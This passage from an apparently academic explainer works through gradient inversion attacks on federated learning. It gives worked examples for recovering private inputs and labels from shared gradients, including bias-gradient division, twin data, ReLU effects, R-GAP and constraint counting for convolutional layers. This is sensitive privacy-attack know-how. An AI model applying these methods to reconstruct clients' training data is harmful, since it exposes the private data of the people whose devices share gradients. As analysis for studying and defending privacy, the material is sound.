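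In one example, the last layer has weights w = (0.5, −1), the input is x = (3, 1) and the label is 1. The score is 0.5, and ∇w is −0.378 times x, or about (−1.133, −0.378).

1. If x came out of a ReLU, its entries can't be negative. The entries of ∇w are negative, so ∇z is negative and the label is 1.
2. ⟨∇w, w⟩ = −0.566 + 0.378 = −0.189 (before rounding), so μ is 0.50 or 2.51.
3. If μ = 0.50, then ∇z = −0.378, and dividing ∇w by it gives (3, 1).
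4. If μ = 2.51, then ∇z = −0.075, and the input comes out as about (15, 5).

Both candidates produce exactly the gradient that the client sent, and Zhu and Blaschko call the false one twin data. The unknown scale allowed infinitely many candidates, and now only two remain. An observer can also make a good guess between them. At the turning point, μ = 1.28, the model gives the true class a probability of 78%, so if the model was probably more confident in the true class than that, the larger root is the better guess. The false root can then be tiny. If the true margin is 5, for example, the false root is about 0.07, which makes the false input 72 times fainter than the real one.

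The ambiguity depends on the loss. For the exponential loss, e^(−μ), the product of μ and the loss's slope is −μe^(−μ). This also has a turning point, at μ = 1, so two values of μ can give the same product. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − μ), has slope −1 wherever it isn't flat, so an observer who sees a nonzero gradient knows that ∇z = −y without solving an equation.

### Reading one label from the signs

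With more than two classes, softmax and cross-entropy normally follow the last layer, which gives ∇z = p − y. The probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the entry of ∇z for the true class is negative and all the others are positive. In the earlier example, with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the second class correct, ∇z = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and the position of the negative entry gives the label.

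If the layer has a bias, the observer can read these signs from ∇b. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that the weight gradient is enough. Row i of ∇W is ∇z_i xᵀ, with the same x in every row. When x comes from ReLU or a sigmoid, the row with negative entries belongs to the true class. When x can have either sign, the observer looks for the row whose dot product with every other row is zero or negative.

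They compared the sign rule with the search method of Zhu, Liu and Han, which estimates the label along with the image. With a randomly initialised network, the search found the right label in 89.9%, 83.3% and 79.1% of cases on three image datasets, while the sign rule found it every time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues correctly read all 120 labels they tested from the bias gradients of trained models.

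The rule has exceptions. Wang and colleagues found it 95.6% to 100% accurate on three datasets, and traced the failures to random networks that gave a wrong class a probability of 1. Then ∇z is 1 for that class, −1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, so the two nonzero rows are exact opposites and comparing them can't show which row is the true class's. A two-class softmax always has this problem, because its two output derivatives sum to zero. In both cases the observer can still find the label if x has no negative entries or the layer has a bias.

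Soft labels break the rule more thoroughly. Suppose the client trains with the label (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the model predicts (0.93, 0.06, 0.01). Then ∇z = (0.03, 0.01, −0.04), and the minus sign marks the third class instead of the first. The rule also needs the gradient of a single example, as Zhao and colleagues state.

### The scale of a softmax layer

The label alone doesn't reveal the scale, but it makes the scale the only unknown. A guess cx for the last layer's input has the output cz and needs the output gradient ∇z/c. To fit the loss it has to satisfy

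**softmax(cz) − y = ∇z / c**

The observer doesn't know x, but any tied set of guesses from the four-step recovery is a multiple of the true values, so trying multiples of that set is the same as trying values of c. The true scale, c = 1, always satisfies the equation, and the observer needs to know whether any other value does.

Consider three classes with the first one correct. Let W have rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −2), and let x = (2, 1). Then z = (3, 1, 0), the probabilities are (0.844, 0.114, 0.042), and ∇z = (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042). The entry for the true class gives one equation in c, and solving it numerically gives two roots, 1 and about 0.334. This is the logistic ambiguity again. But there are two more entries, and the false root fails both:

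| Class | ∇z / c at c = 0.334 | softmax(cz) − y at c = 0.334 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | −0.468 | −0.468 |
| 2 | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| 3 | 0.126 | 0.195 |

This holds in general. For a wrong class, ∇z_i is simply p_i, and by the definition of softmax the ratio of two probabilities is

p_i / p_j = e^(z_i − z_j)

The observer can see p_i / p_j, because it is the ratio of rows i and j of ∇W. Changing the scale leaves this ratio alone but multiplies z_i − z_j by c. So two wrong classes with different probabilities rule out every scale except the true one, and the observer can find it without searching:

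1. Rows 2 and 3 of ∇W are (0.2284, 0.1142) and (0.0840, 0.0420). Their ratio is 2.72, whose logarithm is 1.00, so z_2 − z_3 = 1.
2. Row 2 of W minus row 3 is (−1, 3). Its dot product with row 2 of ∇W is 0.1142.
3. With the real x, that dot product has to be 1. Dividing row 2 of ∇W by 0.1142 gives (2, 1).

A two-class softmax has only one wrong class, so this step can't be used. Its equation is the logistic one with μ equal to the difference between the two outputs, and every correct prediction except one at the turning point leaves two candidates. The same happens with more classes if all the wrong ones have exactly equal probabilities. This is unlikely in a trained model, but it happens when the last layer's weights all start at zero. In that case the observer doesn't need the equation, because the output is zero for any input, so every probability is 1 divided by the number of classes and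 ∇z follows from the label.

Wang and colleagues address the harder case of smoothed labels, in which the client moves an unknown share of the weight from the true class to all classes equally. For each trial scale, they compute the label that would produce the gradient. In a smoothed label, all entries except the largest are equal, so they search for the scale that makes the variance of those entries zero. With 1,000 images from each of three datasets, they recovered over 99% of the labels.

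The search can go wrong on trained networks. In one case an ordinary optimiser could settle on a multiplier of 2.24 when the right one was 4.27. The variance at 2.24 was small but not zero, so this was an optimiser error and not a second solution. When the ordinary optimiser fails, a slower method that tries many values at once replaces it. The search can also fail when predictions are very confident, because the right multiplier can then lie above the search's upper limit.

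Once they knew the scale of the last layer, Wang and colleagues worked backward through a fully connected network without biases and reconstructed 100 images with smoothed labels at an average PSNR of 51. A viewer can't see any difference from the originals at that level, so removing the biases protected very little.

All of this depends on the label having few possible values. In a regression model with squared error, ½(z − y)², the target isn't limited in this way. The output gradient is z − y, so for any scale c, the target y′ = cz − ∇z/c fits the gradients exactly. The loss therefore doesn't narrow down the scale unless the observer knows something about the target.

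### Borrowing the scale from other data

Sometimes neither method is available, for example when a network has no biases and the client encrypts the last layer's gradient. The observer can then estimate the scale from similar data, such as public images of the same kind. They run the model on this data to measure how large the layer's activations typically are, then choose the scale that gives the client's example activations of about that size.

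Suppose the example layer has no bias and the entries of its input x sum to 6 on average over the public data. The top row of ∇W, (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), sums to 2.5. Multiplying it by 2.4 to make it sum to 6 gives (1.2, 3.6, 1.2), which is 20% too large in every entry because the real x sums to 5. The estimate of z is also 20% too large, and those of ∇z and ∇x are about 17% too small, but the directions of all four are exact.

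The error is the distance between this example and the average example. Collecting more public data improves the average but doesn't bring this example closer to it, and if the public data come from a different population, the average is also wrong.

Estimating every entry separately is worse for a single example. If the observer takes the typical output to be (4, 2) and divides the diagonal products (1.5, −2) by it, the result is (0.375, −1) instead of (0.5, −1), so even the direction is wrong. An observer who wants only the label can tolerate this error, because dividing by a positive estimate never changes a sign. Estimated activations therefore appear mostly in label attacks, including Zhang and Chow's attack on clients that encrypt the last layer.

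The table compares the methods for the gradient of one example.

| Method | What it needs besides W and ∇W | Result | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the bias gradient | ∇b of this layer, or of a later one with only fully connected layers between | Exact x | No biases, or ∇z = 0 |
| Solve for the margin | Two classes, logistic loss | Exact x, or two candidates if the model was right | ∇z = 0 |
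| Compare wrong classes under softmax | One-hot label, at least three classes | Exact x | Wrong classes equally likely, or soft labels |
| Search over the scale under softmax | The kind of soft label used | Nearly exact x | Optimiser stops at a false minimum, or the scale is beyond its limit |
| Use typical activations | Similar data | x with the right direction and an approximate size | Unusual example, or data from a different population |

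## What ReLU hides and what it preserves

Both neurons in the worked example have had positive outputs so far, but in a real layer many outputs are negative. A neuron is active for a given input if z_i > 0 and inactive otherwise. According to *SPEAR*, roughly half the neurons in a randomly initialised layer are inactive.

To see the effect, give the example layer a third neuron with weights (−1, −1, 1) and no bias, and put one more layer after it:

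- The input is still x = (1, 3, 1), so the third output is −1 − 3 + 1 = −3. Now z = (3, 2, −3) and a = (3, 2, 0).
- The next layer is the last. It has a single output s and weights u = (0.5, −1, 4), so s = 1.5 − 2 + 0 = −0.5.
- The loss is the squared error ½(s − t)² with target t = −1.5. Its derivative with respect to s is s − t = 1, so ∇a = (0.5, −1, 4).

As before, the derivative passes back through ReLU only where the neuron is active:

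∇z_i = ∇a_i if z_i > 0, and ∇z_i = 0 otherwise

So ∇z = (0.5, −1, 0), and the client returns ∇W with rows (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), (−1, −3, −1) and (0, 0, 0). The input gradient is still (0.5, −1, 2), because the new neuron adds nothing to it.

### Reading a row of zeros

The zero third row suggests at most that z_3 is zero or negative, and it doesn't prove this, because an active neuron also has a zero row if the loss doesn't depend on its activation, for example when all its outgoing weights are zero. The next layer's weight gradient distinguishes the two cases. Its column i is a_i times that layer's output gradient, so a zero column in an otherwise nonzero matrix means a_i = 0. Here ∇u = (3, 2, 0), so the third neuron was inactive.

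With one example, the observer doesn't need the missing row, because it would only be another multiple of x. Once the observer has x up to scale, multiplying it by W gives all of z up to the same scale, including the −3 that ReLU removed.

ReLU also reveals the sign of the unknown scale. The four-step recovery from the bias-free layer ended with the guess x = (−1, −3, −1). This input would give outputs (−3, −2, 3), so the first two neurons would be inactive and their rows of ∇W would be zero. Those rows are not zero, so the observer reverses the sign and gets (1, 3, 1). The scale is still unknown, but it must be positive.

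When a fully connected layer's input x is the data itself, ReLU protects x only if it makes every neuron inactive, because one active neuron with a nonzero derivative is enough to reveal x up to scale. If each of 100 neurons is inactive with probability one half, independently, the chance that all of them are is about 1 in 10³⁰. *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) states that ReLU "naturally prevents the full reconstruction" of training data, because inactive neurons return no gradient, whereas sigmoid and tanh pass gradients back almost without loss. That paper studies gradient matching, which has trouble with ReLU anyway, but its claim is wrong for a layer like this one.

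Zeros matter more in convolutional layers, where the kernel's gradient often has too few entries to determine the input. Zhu and Blaschko add the equations Wx = z, using outputs they have already recovered from the next layer. Each zero activation removes one of these equations, because the observer then knows only that z_i ≤ 0.

### The product identity

Although ReLU changes both an output and its derivative, it doesn't change their product:

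**∇z ⊙ z = ∇a ⊙ a**

The identity ∇z ⊙ z = ∇a ⊙ a holds because the two products are equal for every neuron i. If z_i > 0, then a_i = z_i and ∇z_i = ∇a_i, so the products are equal. If z_i ≤ 0, then ∇z_i = 0 and a_i = 0, so both products are zero, whatever the values of z_i and ∇a_i. In the example, ∇z ⊙ z = (1.5, −2, 0 · −3) and ∇a ⊙ a = (1.5, −2, 4 · 0), which both equal (1.5, −2, 0).

Zhang and Chow combine this with the diagonal identity, which gives diag(∇W Wᵀ) = ∇a ⊙ a. An observer who knows a can then divide to get ∇a:

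- First neuron: 1.5 / 3 = 0.5
- Second neuron: −2 / 2 = −1
- Third neuron: 0 / 0, which is undefined

The true third entry of ∇a is 4, but no formula can recover it from this layer's gradients. If ∇a_3 were −7 or 1,000, ReLU would still multiply it by zero, so the client would return the same ∇W, the same ∇b if the layer had a bias, and the same gradients for all earlier layers. The value 4 is the next layer's weight u_3 = 4 times the derivative with respect to s, which is 1. An observer needs that layer's weights and output gradient to compute it.

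This matters for Zhang and Chow's attack, which works forwards to the encrypted last layer and so needs every entry of ∇a, the next layer's input gradient. Their theorem computes ∇a either by the division above or from ∇x as (WWᵀ)⁻¹W∇x. They state the condition that all activations are nonzero only for the division, but their proof uses it for both. The second formula actually returns ∇z, which is (0.5, −1, 0) in the example, so its third entry differs from that of ∇a by 4.

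In practice they divide by typical activations, which are positive for nearly every neuron, so the division rarely fails outright. If the typical activations are (3, 2, 1), the division also gives (0.5, −1, 0), so the observer gets a plausible zero where the calculation should have failed. Zhang and Chow still report accurate label recovery on batches of up to 512 examples, so their attack evidently tolerates these errors, though exact reconstruction wouldn't.

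### The same inner product in every layer

Adding up the product identity over the neurons gives ∇z · z = ∇a · a. Let W′ be the next layer's weight matrix and x′ = a its input, so that ∇x′ = ∇a. Using the trace form once for each layer,

**⟨∇W, W⟩ = ∇z · z = ∇a · a = ∇x′ · x′ = ⟨∇W′, W′⟩**

Repeating the step shows that ⟨∇W, W⟩ is the same in every layer of a ReLU network without biases. In the example, it is −0.5 for the first layer, since the new row adds zero, and 3 · 0.5 + 2 · (−1) + 0 · 4 = −0.5 for the last layer.

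The proof also covers leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative outputs by a small slope α instead of replacing them with zero. For a negative output, a_i = αz_i and ∇z_i = α∇a_i, so ∇a_i a_i and ∇z_i z_i both equal α∇a_i z_i.

*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) contains a shorter proof. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 1.01 and dividing those in the next layer by 1.01 leaves the loss unchanged, because a positive factor passes through ReLU and the two changes cancel. For very small changes, the first layer's effect on the loss is proportional to ⟨∇W, W⟩ and the second layer's to −⟨∇W′, W′⟩, so the two inner products must be equal.

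The equality also holds for each neuron, between the weights going into it and those coming out. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, while studying why some methods for pruning a network before training delete an entire layer, which makes the network untrainable. These methods score each weight by roughly its value times its gradient. The scores add up to the same total in every layer, so the weights in a large layer have low scores on average, and the methods remove them first.

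An observer who already has all the gradients can use the equality only as a check. The unknown scale c cancels in every layer's inner product, so all the layers of a ten-layer network have the same inner product, which gives no information about c. If the inner products differ, the client may have added noise or dropped small entries, or the network may have biases. Tanaka and colleagues show that when the current layer has a bias b, the next layer's inner product equals the current layer's plus ∇b · b. If the example has b = (1, −1, 0) and its target changes to 0, so that the derivative with respect to s is still 1, the first layer's inner product is −0.5, ∇b · b is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the last layer's inner product is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.

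The check is more useful when the client withholds the last layer's gradient. In a two-class network with the logistic loss and no biases, the observer can compute the last layer's inner product from the first layer and solve for the margin as before. The observer then takes the direction of x from a row of ∇W, runs it through the network, and rescales it until the score's magnitude matches the margin's. The inner product also reveals the label, because it is negative when the model's prediction was correct. Recovering x this way requires the last layer's weights, which the server has in the first round but may not have later if the client encrypts that layer's updates.

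### Twin data

A correct two-class prediction usually leaves two possible margins, such as 0.50 and 2.51. In a ReLU network without biases, the earlier layers' gradients can't rule out the false margin, because the input that would produce it, the twin data, gives the same gradient as the real input in every layer.

Suppose c is positive and the client's input were cx instead of x. Every output in the first layer is then c times as large, so the same neurons are active, and the same is true in each later layer. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis*, describe ReLU as a gate and point out that the gradient flows back only along the paths that were active on the way forward. With the gates unchanged, scaling the input has two effects:

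1. Every layer's input, and the margin, are c times as large.
2. Every layer's output gradient changes by one common factor r, the slope of the loss at the new margin divided by its slope at the old one.

Each layer's weight gradient is the product of its output gradient and its input, so it changes by the factor rc. If rc = 1, both inputs give the same gradients throughout the network. This happens exactly when the margin times the slope is the same for both, which is the equation with two roots.

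We can check this numerically by keeping the example's first layer and making the last layer a two-class classifier with weights w = (0.17, 1, −2). We use the logistic loss and the label 1. The input (1, 3, 1) has the score 0.17 · 3 + 1 · 2 = 2.51. The other root is about 0.4995, so the twin is the input multiplied by 0.4995/2.51, or about 0.199.

| | Real input | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 3, 1) | (0.199, 0.597, 0.199) |
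| a | (3, 2, 0) | (0.597, 0.398, 0) |
| Margin | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| Derivative with respect to the score | −0.0752 | −0.3776 |
| Gradient of w | (−0.225, −0.150, 0) | (−0.225, −0.150, 0) |
| ∇W, first row | (−0.013, −0.038, −0.013) | (−0.013, −0.038, −0.013) |
| ∇W, second row | (−0.075, −0.225, −0.075) | (−0.075, −0.225, −0.075) |
| ∇W, third row | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The derivative is about five times as large for the twin and the activations are about five times smaller, so the products agree.

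The twin is smaller than the real input, as Zhu and Blaschko describe it, when the real margin is above the turning point of 1.28. For a correct prediction with a smaller margin, the twin is larger than the real input, and the observer can sometimes discard it because its pixel values would be too large for an image.

They also started a gradient-matching search near a twin, and it converged to the twin instead of the real image. They think this partly explains why such searches depend heavily on their starting point. A random starting image tends to have a score near zero, closer to a faint twin's score than to the real image's. It makes little difference to privacy which one the observer finds, because the twin is the same picture at a different brightness.

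A single bias in any layer with a nonzero output gradient removes the ambiguity. In the example, a bias on the last layer would have the gradient −0.0752 for the real input and −0.3776 for the twin. Adding a third class usually removes the ambiguity too, as long as the labels are one-hot.

A smooth activation such as sigmoid generally removes it too. With sigmoid, the first two neurons have z = (3, 2) and activations (0.953, 0.881). Suppose the margin is again 2.51, so that a twin's activations would have to be 0.199 times as large, or (0.190, 0.175), which requires z = (−1.45, −1.55). But the twin has to be a multiple of x to produce the same ∇W, so its z has to be a multiple of (3, 2), and (−1.45, −1.55) isn't one.

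The same property makes the inner products of different layers unequal. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this mismatch the "homogeneity defect" and shows that it is zero when scaling z scales the activation by the same factor.

### Activations that pass every output back

ReLU loses ∇a at an inactive neuron because its slope there is zero. Leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh have nonzero slopes everywhere and are invertible, so a determines z. The table shows what each does to the example's third neuron, where z = −3 and ∇a = 4.

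| Activation | a | Slope | ∇z | ∇z times z | ∇a times a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, α = 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Sigmoid | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.181 | −0.542 | 0.190 |
| Tanh | −0.995 | 0.0099 | 0.039 | −0.118 | −3.980 |

In every row but the first, dividing ∇z by the slope recovers the 4. Leaky ReLU is the only one of the four that lets ∇a be recovered at every neuron and also satisfies the product identity. A leaky-ReLU network without biases therefore hides no derivatives but still has twin data.

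An observer working backwards through the network can compute ∇z from ∇a even if the activation isn't invertible. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) writes the slopes of common activations in terms of the output a, for example a(1 − a) for sigmoid and 1 − a² for tanh. The observer already has a, because it is the next layer's input, and can multiply ∇a by the slope to get ∇z. This works for ReLU too, although the opposite calculation, from ∇z to ∇a, fails at inactive neurons.

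Dividing ∇z by the slope to recover ∇a is also unreliable when the slope is tiny. For sigmoid at z = 10 the slope is about 0.000045, so the division magnifies any error in ∇z about 22,000 times. With rounded or noisy gradients, such a neuron hides ∇a almost as well as an inactive ReLU. However, ReLU's exact zeros help an observer separate a batch into its examples. Bouros and Liavas point out that the guarantees of exact batch attacks don't directly extend to activations without such zeros.

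An activation's invertibility is a poor guide to how well an attack will work in practice. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the CI-Net attack reconstructed images from a sigmoid network but failed with the other activations tested, including tanh, which is also invertible. The paper explains that most inputs to the activation lay between −2 and 2, where sigmoid is nearly linear.

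Zhu and Blaschko compared sigmoid with leaky ReLU on LeNet, a small convolutional network. With sigmoid, the mean squared error was 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ for gradient matching and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for their closed-form attack. With leaky ReLU, the error rose to 0.052 for gradient matching and fell to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the closed-form attack. They found that sigmoid makes each layer's equations more sensitive to small errors. The closed-form attack solves the layers one after another back to the image, so these errors build up.

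## Invertibility: carrying values and gradients from layer to layer

In a layer-by-layer attack, an observer who knows W can always compute z from x, and ∇x from ∇z, by multiplying. Recovering x from a layer's own gradients takes only a division. The observer needs to invert a matrix only to compute x from z or ∇z from ∇x.

| The observer has | and wants | Formula | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇W and ∇b | x | row i of ∇W divided by ∇b_i | some ∇b_i ≠ 0 |
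| ∇x | ∇z | (WWᵀ)⁻¹W∇x | full row rank, so no more outputs than inputs |
| z | x | (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz | full column rank, so at least as many outputs as inputs |

If the layer has a bias, the observer subtracts b from z before using the last formula. Only a square W with independent rows satisfies both rank conditions.

Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers the input about as accurately as the computer's arithmetic allows. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), a study of whether Apple's Private Cloud Compute can prove that it doesn't learn from images, tested a program that secretly keeps part of a gradient. The network's first layer had eight neurons, and the program stored the weight and bias gradients of the one with the largest bias gradient. For all 27 photographs, the division gave the 64 × 64 input with no pixel off by more than 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is the size of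 a single-precision rounding error.

### From the input gradient to the output gradient

Zhang and Chow state the formula for ∇z as their Lemma 2. It follows from ∇x = Wᵀ∇z. Multiplying both sides by W gives W∇x = WWᵀ∇z, and if WWᵀ is invertible, multiplying both sides by its inverse gives ∇z.

In the two-output example layer, W has rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and ∇x = (0.5, −1, 2).

- W∇x = (0.5 + 4, −1 − 2) = (4.5, −3).
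- WWᵀ has rows (5, −2) and (−2, 2). Its inverse has rows (2, 2) and (2, 5), all divided by 6.
- The product is ((9 − 6)/6, (9 − 15)/6) = (0.5, −1), which is the correct ∇z.

Zhang and Chow's longer proof starts from the input-side identity and cancels x at the end, so it needs a nonzero x, though the lemma doesn't. They also state that WWᵀ "is actually invertible" without giving a reason. This is an assumption about the layer, and it fails whenever the layer has more outputs than inputs. For example, the last layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 features on the ImageNet dataset. Its WWᵀ is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank at most 512, so it has no inverse.

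In the earlier two-layer example, the input gradient doesn't determine the output gradient ∇z. The matrix V has rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and ∇z = (0.5, −1, 2), so the input gradient is Vᵀ∇z = (−2.5, 1). But Vᵀ maps (2, −1, 1) to zero, so adding any multiple of this vector to ∇z gives the same input gradient. The vectors that Vᵀ maps to zero form its null space, and the observer knows ∇z only up to a vector in this space. The pseudoinverse returns the shortest candidate, about (−0.83, −0.33, 1.33), whose first entry has the wrong sign. For the ResNet-18 layer, the null space has at least 488 dimensions.

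Two kinds of extra information can help:

- If the observer also has the layer's weight gradient, any nonzero column gives the direction of ∇z, and ∇x fixes its scale. The lemma is therefore mainly useful when the client withholds that gradient, as in Zhang and Chow's attack, which chains the formula through encrypted layers to find labels.
- If the observer knows which neurons ReLU made inactive, their entries of ∇z are zero and their rows drop out. A layer with 100 inputs and 150 outputs fails the condition, but if only 75 neurons are active, the remaining 75 rows are usually independent.

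### From the output to the input

V has the right shape for this step, and its output was z = (1, 3, 1). VᵀV has rows (3, 0) and (0, 2), and Vᵀz = (3, 4), so the formula gives (3/3, 4/2) = (1, 2), which is the private input.

The input of the two-output example layer cannot be recovered from its output alone, because z = (3, 2) gives two equations for three unknowns. W maps (−2, 1, 1) to zero, so every vector (1, 3, 1) + t(−2, 1, 1) has the same output. The pseudoinverse returns about (1.67, 2.67, 0.67) instead of the real input, (1, 3, 1).

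ReLU makes the condition stricter because the observer learns z only for active neurons. If half the neurons are inactive, the layer needs about twice as many outputs as inputs.

### Condition numbers

Even when W satisfies the rank condition, a small error in the estimated output can make the recovered input useless. Suppose W has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), and the output is (2, 2.01), so the input is (1, 1). If the observer estimates the second output as 2.02 instead, the formula gives (0, 2).

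The condition number measures this sensitivity. It is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, divided by the smallest. For an invertible matrix, the relative error in the recovered input is at most the condition number times the relative error in the output. The matrix above has a condition number of about 402, and a 0.35% error in its output became a 100% error in the recovered input.

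The formulas with (WWᵀ)⁻¹ and (WᵀW)⁻¹ lose precision unnecessarily, because multiplying a matrix by its transpose squares the condition number, here to about 160,000. In single precision, rounding alone could then cause an error of about 1%. Computing the pseudoinverse directly from W, as standard software does, keeps the error to a few thousandths of a percent.

Across several layers, the worst-case factors multiply, because an error in one layer's input becomes an error in the previous layer's output, and the previous layer's matrix can magnify it again.

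### R-GAP, one layer at a time

R-GAP (recursive gradient attack on privacy), the closed-form attack of Zhu and Blaschko, combines the steps above. They derive it for one image and a two-class network:

1. At the last layer, find the margin from ⟨∇w, w⟩ and the label from the signs. These give ∇z, and dividing ∇w by it gives the layer's input, which is the previous layer's activation a.
2. Multiply by the weights to get ∇a for the previous layer, then by the slope of the activation function to get its ∇z. Undo the activation to get its z.
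3. Collect the equations for that layer's input x. The weight constraints are Wx = z, and the gradient constraints are ∇z_i x_j = ∇W_ij, one for each weight.
4. Stack both sets into one linear system, solve it with the pseudoinverse, and repeat from step 2 until x is the image.

We can follow these steps on the two-class ReLU network from the twin-data example. Its last layer has weights w = (0.17, 1, −2), and its first layer has rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

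- ⟨∇w, w⟩ = −0.189, so the margin is 2.51 or 0.50. Suppose the observer correctly picks 2.51.
- The last layer's output gradient is then −0.0752, and dividing gives a = (3, 2, 0).
- Passing back through the weights and ReLU gives ∇z = (−0.0128, −0.0752, 0).
- The active neurons give the weight constraints x_1 + 2x_3 = 3 and x_2 − x_3 = 2. The third neuron gives none.
- The gradient constraints from the second neuron are −0.0752x_1 = −0.0752, −0.0752x_2 = −0.2255 and −0.0752x_3 = −0.0752. They alone give x = (1, 3, 1).

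In a fully connected layer, the gradient constraints suffice whenever ∇z isn't zero, because each one contains a single unknown. The weight constraints help there only by averaging out noise. Convolutional layers need both kinds of constraint.

### Why convolution is harder

Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *R-CONV*, illustrate the difficulty with a 3 × 3 input, x_1 to x_9, and a 2 × 2 kernel. The kernel fits in four positions, so the layer has four outputs. A fully connected layer of this size would have 36 weights, and its gradient would contain every product ∇z_i x_j separately. The kernel has only four weights, each used in all four positions, so the gradient of the top-left weight is a sum:

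∂L/∂w_1 = ∇z_1 x_1 + ∇z_2 x_2 + ∇z_3 x_4 + ∇z_4 x_5

One kernel therefore gives four gradient constraints and four weight constraints for nine unknowns, but only seven of these eight equations are independent. Multiplying each gradient constraint by its weight and summing gives the same equation as multiplying each weight constraint by its ∇z_i and summing. This equation is the trace form ⟨∇W, W⟩ = ∇z · z again.

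A layer with F kernels has one such overlap for every ordered pair of kernels, including each kernel with itself, so it normally loses F² equations. This explains some of the numbers in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*. One of its networks applies six 4 × 4 kernels to a 32 × 32 colour image, moving two pixels at a time. The image has 3,072 unknowns, and the layer's 1,350 outputs and 288 weights give 1,638 equations, which is 1,434 too few. The paper measured a shortfall of 1,470, and the additional 36 are the 6² lost equations.

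### Counting constraints

Zhu and Blaschko turned this kind of counting into a rank analysis index for each layer:

**index = inputs − weights − outputs − virtual constraints**

The equations can't determine the layer's input if the index is positive, but they can if it is negative and enough of the equations are independent. The layer with the largest index determines how well the attack can work on the whole network.

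Virtual constraints come from earlier layers. V turns two numbers into three, so its outputs always satisfy a linear equation, here 2z_1 − z_2 + z_3 = 0. If V comes before the two-output example layer and all of V's neurons are active, the example layer's input satisfies this equation too. The example layer's own outputs give only x_1 + 2x_3 = 3 and x_2 − x_3 = 2, which don't determine the input. Adding the equation from V leaves exactly one solution, (1, 3, 1).

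If the activation function between the layers is curved, the virtual constraints are not linear, so R-GAP's linear system can't include them. Gradient matching uses them automatically because it runs every candidate image through the whole network.

To test the index, Zhu and Blaschko reconstructed CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs) from five networks. They estimate that people can't see errors of about 10⁻⁴ or less.

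| Largest index in the network | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| −484 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| −208 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 316 | 0.013 |
| 405 | 0.056 |
| 405 | 0.063 |

The order is right, but five networks are a small sample. Of the two networks with an index of 405, one had many more parameters, but the extra gradients didn't help because the shortage was in a layer close to the image.

The index also led to a change to ResNet-18, whose skip connections add a block's input to its output. An observer who knows a block's output and the values added to its input can subtract those values from the output to get the input. Removing the third block's skip connection raised the index substantially and nearly tripled the reconstruction error, without reducing accuracy. Removing the eighth block's connection changed neither the index nor the error.

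In the much deeper ResNet-101, the index was about −14,000 with or without a connection removed. The error was 0.96 for the original network, and 1.8 and 1.3 for two altered versions, so the attack failed on all three even though the index implied full recovery was possible. The index is better for ruling out an attack than for predicting its success. Zhu and Blaschko describe it as an upper bound on the risk.

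### How R-GAP performed

Zhu and Blaschko compared R-GAP with the gradient-matching search of Zhu, Liu and Han, and gave the search the correct label. They used a randomly initialised network, CNN6, with six convolutional layers and leaky ReLU, and a variant, CNN6-d, whose second layer has only 20 output channels. CNN6-d has enough equations only if the observer uses virtual constraints.

| Mean squared error | CNN6, CIFAR-10 | CNN6-d, CIFAR-10 | CNN6, MNIST digits | CNN6-d, MNIST digits |
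|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-GAP | 0.010 | 1.4 | 0.00019 | 0.0090 |
| Gradient matching | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.00042 | 0.0012 |

R-GAP was better than gradient matching on CNN6 and much worse on CNN6-d, while gradient matching hardly changed between the two networks on the CIFAR-10 images. Failed reconstructions have visible speckle, so an observer can run both attacks and keep the smoother image. Choosing images this way reduced the CNN6 error on CIFAR-10 to 0.0069.

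In their LeNet experiments, the stacked systems of the three convolutional layers, counting from the image, had condition numbers of about 18,000, 6,100 and 32 with sigmoid, and about 1,200, 1,300 and 14 with leaky ReLU. Multiplying the three numbers for each activation gives a worst-case magnification about 160 times larger with sigmoid, which fits R-GAP's much larger error with sigmoid.

Gradient matching had the opposite pattern. Zhu and Blaschko suggest that badly conditioned layers force the search to reach a better result, because any error in a later layer would grow in the layers before it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Starting the search from R-GAP's image gave an error of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ on the sigmoid network after 8% of the usual iterations. On the leaky ReLU network, the same procedure raised the error of R-GAP's nearly perfect image to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴.

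Depth makes the problem worse. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) applied R-GAP to networks with six and ten convolutional layers and found that the error grew at each layer on the way back to the image. The paper also tried replacing the pseudoinverse with a search restricted to images that a generative model can produce. This helped when used at one or two layers that had too few equations, but it failed when used at every layer. An imperfect generative model adds its own error, so the paper advises against using it where the equations suffice.

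Bouros and Liavas apply the limits from all the fully connected layers at once, as penalties in their search, instead of working from layer to layer, so errors don't carry over from one layer to another.

### COPA and its successor

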